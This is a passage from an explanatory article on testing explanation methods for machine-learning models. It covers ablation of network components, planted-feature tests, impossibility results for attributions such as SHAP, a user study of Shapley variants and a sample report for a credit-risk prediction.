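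In a photograph, the closest substitute for a pixel is usually its neighbour, so a method that removes scattered pixels leaves more substitutes in place than one that removes a whole object. The two successful methods tended to remove whole objects, so part of their advantage may come from the smoothness of their maps. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) supports this suspicion, as smoothing one method's maps improved its result on this test until it matched two methods whose maps were already smooth. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) also reports a persistent bias towards blurry maps.

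*GANMEX* (2020) objects that the test measures which pixels are informative in the dataset more than which ones the original network used. The same objection applies to LOCO.

### Removing parts of a network

Researchers also switch off components inside a network to find out what they do. A transformer, the usual design for language models, keeps a list of numbers for each position in the text. Each layer takes these numbers as input and adds its output to them. An attention head is a part of a layer that moves information from one position to another. Researchers ablate a head by replacing its output, then measure how the score of the model's answer changes.

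Researchers who switch off an internal component also have to choose what replaces its output. Suppose an attention head always outputs 4 or 6, depending on the prompt, and a later layer subtracts 5 to recover a signal of −1 or +1.

- Zero ablation sets the output to 0. The later layer then computes −5, a value that never occurs normally, so most of the damage has nothing to do with the signal.
- Mean ablation sets the output to 5. This removes only the signal, although the head never outputs 5 itself.
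- Resampling uses the head's output on another prompt, so the value is always 4 or 6. But the other components still have their outputs for the original prompt, so the combination is a hybrid. If two heads both carry a person's name, one may now carry "Mary" and the other "John".

Later layers may also compensate for the missing part. In *The Hydra Effect* (2023), researchers replaced one attention layer's output with its output on other prompts, then measured each layer's direct contribution to the score of the most likely next word. Another attention layer's output changed and made up for some of the loss. This happened even in models trained without dropout, a technique that switches off random parts of a network during training and so might train it to work with parts missing.

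Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, found the same effect for single attention heads across several model families and sizes. The repair was usually incomplete and varied a lot between prompts. Sometimes the repair exceeded the loss, so ablation would assign negative credit to a head that had supported the answer.

Rushing and Nanda attribute part of the repair to normalisation, which rescales the running total to a roughly fixed size before the model computes its output. Suppose two heads add 3 and 4 to separate places in the total, and the answer's score is the sum of the two after rescaling to length 1. The length of (3, 4) is 5, so the score is 3/5 + 4/5 = 1.4. If we remove the first head, the length falls to 4 and the score is 4/4 = 1. The first head had contributed 0.6 directly, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.4, because rescaling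 raises the second head's contribution from 0.8 to 1.

An analyst can measure the direct contribution by holding the rescaling factor and all later outputs at their original values during the ablation. This excludes the repair but creates another hybrid, because those outputs come from a run in which the head was active. Reporting both numbers, 0.6 and 0.4 in this example, is better because they measure different things.

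Finding which components to remove together is also harder than finding duplicate passages. Both bridge passages were visible in the prompt, but a backup component may do little until another one is ablated. The analyst has to ablate the first component, record which later components change their output, and then ablate those as well.

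## Testing explanations against known answers and real users

A loan officer who sees the correct credits for model A, 2 for the bank's count of missed payments and 0 for the agency's, will probably find them sensible. Credits of 0 and 2 would be wrong for model A, but she would find them just as sensible, because in both cases a missed payment raised the risk.

### Plausible and faithful explanations

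Researchers call an explanation plausible if it agrees with what people expect, and faithful if it agrees with what the model does. *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (Zhou, Booth and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the difference with X-rays from a general hospital and a cancer centre. The cancer centre has more cancer cases and stamps the time in the corner of its images, so a model can predict cancer from the stamp. If the model does this, an explanation that highlights a shadow on the lung would convince a radiologist but be wrong. The correct explanation would highlight the stamp, which would look like a fault in the explanation method.

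The stand-in may also be something no expert would think to name. For example, a text model may learn to rely on grammatical habits that happen to occur with one label. Sarpong and Commey point out that an explanation method can match experts' annotations perfectly even though the model relies on something the experts didn't annotate.

A common alternative is the deletion test, which removes features in order of credit and measures how quickly the output changes. It fails when features are redundant, because under model E whichever count the explanation ranks first would appear useless. A better test requires a model whose predictions the analyst can already explain.

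### Planting a feature that the model has to use

Researchers can add a clue to the data and still not know what a model uses. In an earlier test, other researchers used pictures of dogs and birds whose backgrounds matched the labels perfectly, and they treated the background as the correct explanation of a model's predictions. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on those pictures and found that it was accurate on the animal alone, on the background alone and on both together. Because the two clues were redundant, nobody knew how much credit the background should get.

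Their own procedure removes the competing clue first:

1. Take photographs of two similar bird species and replace the species labels with coin flips. Nothing in the photographs now predicts the label.
2. Alter part of every image that has one of the labels, for example by adding a watermark, and leave the other images alone.
3. Train a network and keep it only if it is more than 95% accurate on new images. It can't reach that accuracy without using the alteration.
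4. Measure what share of the credit, ignoring signs, falls inside the altered area. The share should be close to 100%.

The same area counts for unaltered images, because a missing watermark is evidence for the other label.

Zhou and colleagues trained 100 networks on images with five kinds of alteration: blurring, noise, watermarks, and changes of brightness or hue. Seventy networks passed the accuracy check. Of five attribution methods, SHAP did best, placing an average of 69% of the credit in areas that covered 40% of the image. Credit scattered at random would score 40%, so SHAP did better than chance, but it still gave nearly a third of the credit to pixels that couldn't have helped. It also detected large watermarks more easily than small ones, although people need the most help with the small ones.

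In another experiment, they kept each original label with probability r instead of always flipping a coin. The bird then predicts the label with an accuracy of at most r, the alteration predicts it perfectly, and guessing is right half the time. If we divide the accuracy above guessing by Shapley values, the alteration gets at least

½(1 − 0.5) + ½(1 − r) = 0.75 − r/2

out of a total of 0.5, which is a share of 1.5 − r. At r = 0.5 the share has to be 100%. At r = 1 it can be anything from 50% upwards, because the bird and the alteration are then both perfect clues and the data no longer determine which one a network uses. SHAP's share for watermarks fell as r rose, as it should, but its shares for the other alterations showed no such trend.

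The procedure also works on text. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. They trained a network that computes an attention weight for each word, which some researchers treat as a measure of the word's importance. The network was over 97% accurate, so it must have used the articles. Yet articles made up 7.9% of the words and got only 8.6% of the attention. The network mixes information from neighbouring words before it computes the weights, so it can use the articles without giving them high weights. A reader therefore can't find the important words by looking for high weights.

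Zhou and colleagues recommend a "dry run" of this kind before anyone explains the real model. A bank could replace its applicants' outcomes with coin flips, add a column that matches the new outcomes, train a model and check that the column gets nearly all the credit. If the bank adds two identical columns, only their combined credit is known in advance. A dry run is an easy test because one feature dominates, so failing it is more informative than passing.

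### Fifty features with known coefficients

Another way to know the right answer in advance is to generate the data from a formula. Cickovic and Serafino, in *Explainability in machine learning*, a June 2026 post on the Bank of England's staff blog, made two datasets of 50,000 rows and 50 features. The features were independent in one dataset and correlated in the other, with a median absolute correlation of about 0.20 and a few much stronger pairs. In both, the outcome was a weighted sum of the features plus noise.

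They trained a linear regression, a random forest, a gradient-boosted model (trees added one after another to correct earlier errors) and a neural network on each dataset. They then ranked the features by SHAP, LIME, permutation importance and partial dependence, which measures how the average output changes as one feature varies. They compared each method's ranking of the top ten features with the ranking by true coefficients, and repeated the experiment 500 times.

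With independent features, the rank correlation with the truth was close to 1. With correlated features, the median typically fell to between 0.3 and 0.8, depending on the model and method, and some runs gave negative values. For a ranking of ten features, we can translate these numbers into places:

| Rank correlation | Typical error in a feature's rank (root mean square) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 places |
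| 0.8 | 1.8 places |
| 0.3 | 3.4 places |
| 0 (random order) | 4.1 places |

In many runs, one of the three most important features dropped far down the ranking or out of the top ten, while features with little or no effect rose into it.

Cickovic and Serafino conclude that even mild correlation makes these methods unreliable. But the median of 0.20 may understate the dependence, since many weak correlations can add up, as with the ten debts and their total. They also judge explanations against the formula that generated the data, not against what each trained model relied on. If a forest splits on a correlated substitute, a faithful explanation should credit the substitute, but this test would count that as wrong.

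The experiment therefore shows that analysts can't safely infer the causes of an outcome from one model's attributions, but not how much of the error came from the attribution methods and how much from the models. Comparing the rankings with the fitted coefficients as well as the true ones would separate the two sources of error for the linear regression.

They advise sorting related features into groups, such as credit behaviour or socioeconomic status, and reporting each group's contribution to the prediction. They also suggest making structured "what if" changes to the inputs and examining how the output changes.

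### Informative or merely visible

Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested whether attributions respond to what a model has learned or just to what stands out in an image. They used 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs, and made three training sets:

- In the first, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a translucent watermark, so the watermark was informative.
- In the second, half of each had it, so it was uninformative.
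- In the third, no picture had it.

The networks trained on the first set used the watermark. Given pictures of a random dog and a random cat, they gave the dog the higher "dog" score 92% of the time when the new pictures had the same watermark pattern as the training set, but only 79% when the watermark was equally common in dogs and cats. Networks trained on the second set scored about 89% on both tests.

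For each of five methods that trace credit back through a network, Clark and colleagues then divided the average credit per pixel in the watermarked area by the average over the whole picture. The ratio was about 2 when the test picture had a watermark and about 1 when it didn't, whichever training set the network had used. Depending on the method, the watermark's presence explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio. Whether the network had trained on the informative or the uninformative watermark explained only 2% to 3%. An edge detector that ignores the model also highlighted the watermark.

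They next reversed the colour code, so that large numbers stood for dark pixels instead of bright ones. The pictures looked the same and the networks were about as accurate. But the watermarked area got less credit than before under three of the five methods, and in most cases less than the same area without a watermark. One of the three, Integrated Gradients, multiplies each pixel's difference from a baseline by the average slope of the output between the baseline and the picture. With a baseline of zero, a pixel with a value close to zero gets little credit, no matter how the network uses it.

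Part of the credit for an uninformative watermark may be correct. Networks that had never seen the watermark became less accurate when it appeared, so their outputs responded to it. Clark and colleagues also ignored the signs of the credits, and those signs might have shown that the watermark consistently pushed one group of networks towards "dog". Even so, a highlighted watermark on one of these maps isn't enough to conclude that the network learned a shortcut. Someone who already suspects the watermark can run the network on the same pictures with and without it and compare the outputs.

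### What a credit can't reveal about nearby inputs

There is a mathematical reason to prefer such direct comparisons. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, consider methods with two properties:

- A method is complete if the credits sum to f(x) − E[f(X)], where X is drawn from the baseline distribution. This is the efficiency axiom.
- A method is linear if, whenever the model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature gets the credit that its own function would get alone. The functions themselves can be curved.

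SHAP with marginal replacement and Integrated Gradients have both properties. Suppose three models predict default risk from income alone. We explain the prediction for an applicant who earns $50,000 relative to a baseline income of $30,000. We connect the points in the table with straight lines.

| Model | Risk at $30,000 (baseline) | Risk at $45,000 | Risk at $50,000 (applicant) | Risk at $55,000 | Credit for income |
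|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.10 |
| Q | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| R | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −0.10 |

With only one feature, completeness requires its credit to equal f(50,000) − f(30,000). The feature gets the same credit under P and Q, although a raise would increase the applicant's risk under P and reduce it under Q. P and R are identical between $45,000 and $55,000, but the feature's credit under P has the opposite sign from its credit under R.

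The proof generalises this construction. We choose any behaviour for the model near the applicant's value, then raise or lower the function farther away, where some of the baseline values lie. This changes E[f(X)] without affecting the nearby behaviour, so we can make the credit any number. For a model with more features, we use a function that depends only on this one. By linearity, the feature's credit is then the same as in the one-feature case.

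Someone who sees only the credit of 0.10 can't tell P from Q, so she has to answer the same way for both. If she answers "rising" with probability p, she is right about P with probability p and about Q with probability 1 − p. These probabilities sum to 1, just as they would if she ignored the credit and guessed. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that no rule for reading the credits can guarantee a higher sum if the class of models is flexible enough to include such bends, as neural networks are.

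The theorem is about the worst case, so it doesn't mean every reading of a SHAP value is wrong. It also doesn't cover linear models, where the credit reveals the slope. Bilodeau and colleagues tested the methods in practice by training ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. They used the credits to predict whether raising a feature slightly would raise the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to the feature. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every case. The slope of the output did much better on some tabular datasets, but no method did much better than guessing on images.

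The example has only one feature, so correlation can't cause this failure. Conditional replacement fails too, because with one feature it gives the same credits as marginal replacement.

Running the model at $45,000 and $55,000 distinguishes P from Q. Direct testing can also guarantee a correct answer if we know how fast the output can change. Suppose the output never changes by more than the feature does, and we want to know whether raising the feature by up to 0.05 has no effect or changes the output by at least 0.01 at some point. Five runs are enough, with the feature raised by 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05. If any increase in that range changes the output by at least 0.01, then one of the tested increases is within 0.005 of it and must change the output by at least 0.005.

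The number of model runs needed rises steeply when several features can change together. For ten pixels and the same limits, Bilodeau and colleagues calculate that a test using about 20,000 runs would detect a real effect more than 90% of the time and never raise a false alarm. The analyst still has to choose changes that could occur.

### Thirty-seven reviewers and eight kinds of Shapley value

An explanation can be faithful and still not help anyone decide. In *Rethinking XAI Evaluation*, Oliveira e Silva, Jesus and colleagues (2026) asked 37 people, five of them professional fraud analysts, to review cases from five datasets on fraud, credit, income and maternal health. For each case, reviewers saw the model's score and, except in a control condition, a bar chart of the four features with the largest credits, along with short written reasons. Across 3,735 reviews, they decided whether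 the case was a risk and rated their confidence and the clarity of the explanation.

The explanations used eight versions of the Shapley value, which differed only in how they replaced missing features. The table gives odds ratios, relative to the average explanation for clarity and to no explanation for confidence and accuracy. An odds ratio of 1.52 would raise a 50% chance of a "clear" rating to 60%. A fast approximation produced the credits, and the last column shows how often its top feature matched that of a slower, more exact calculation.

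| Source of the missing values | Clarity | Confidence | Accuracy | Top feature matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each feature drawn separately ("joint-marginal") | 1.52 | 1.20 | 1.19 | 82% |
| All drawn from one row (marginal) | 1.18 | 1.11 | 0.76 | 80% |
| Rows similar to the case (conditional) | 1.23 | 1.58 | 0.99 | 63% |
| Altered cases with a different prediction | 1.25 | 1.55 | 1.02 | 53% |
| Rows with scores in a chosen range | 0.68 | 1.30 | 0.79 | 90% |
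| Feature means | 1.17 | 1.49 | 1.05 | 83% |
| Zeros | 0.57 | 1.20 | 1.04 | 90% |
| Evenly spread values | 0.79 | 1.02 | 0.84 | 86% |

Reviewers rated the joint-marginal version the clearest. It ignores every correlation among the missing features, so it can create even more unrealistic hybrids than ordinary marginal replacement. A high clarity rating is therefore no evidence that an explanation uses inputs that could occur.

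No version reliably improved the reviewers' decisions, though the study can't rule out a moderate benefit. For the joint-marginal version, the 95% interval for accuracy runs from about 0.8 to 1.7. Several versions raised the reviewers' confidence, which Oliveira e Silva and colleagues see as a risk of automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine too readily. The two that raised it most also had the least accurate approximations, so reviewers may have felt surer because of charts that often put the wrong feature first.

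The usual numerical measures of explanation quality, such as deletion tests and how few features share the credit, didn't predict higher clarity or confidence. The study included only five professionals, so its results may not carry over to experienced fraud teams. To find out whether explanations help its staff, a bank has to measure the decisions they make with and without explanations.

### A report for one prediction

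Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for studies that publish attributions. It covers the model and output, the definition of a feature, the baseline, the replacement rule, approximation errors, test results and known weaknesses. In their credit-risk example, they disclose a correlation of 0.71 between income and the debt-to-income ratio. But the checklist omits the credits from retrained models and the joint credit of correlated features. A reader needs both to judge how reliable the split of credit between those features is.

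Here is a report that includes them, for the applicant with one missed payment and a bank that has deployed model A:

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Output | Risk score of 2, before any cut-off for refusing the loan |
| Question | How does the deployed model's score respond to each record of missed payments? |
| Replacement rule | Set one count to 0, the value for an applicant with no missed payments, and keep the other |
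| Credits | Bank's count 2, agency's count 0 |
| Realism check | No applicant has the altered records (0, 1) or (1, 0); many have (0, 0) |
| Range across refits | Bank's count 0 to 4 and agency's count −2 to 2, over six equally accurate models |
| Group total | 2 for both counts together, in all six models |
| Direct test | Correcting both records, or only the bank's, lowers the score to 0; correcting only the agency's leaves it at 2 |

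From this, the bank can tell the applicant that the missed payment raised her score by 2 and that the current model uses the record of it in the bank's own file. But because the results vary across refits, the bank can't tell her that the agency's record is unrelated to risk.

An auditor who wants to know what can be learned about the score from each record would instead use conditional replacement and compare against the average score of 1. In all six models, each count then gets a credit of 0.5 and the pair gets 1, and the realism check passes.
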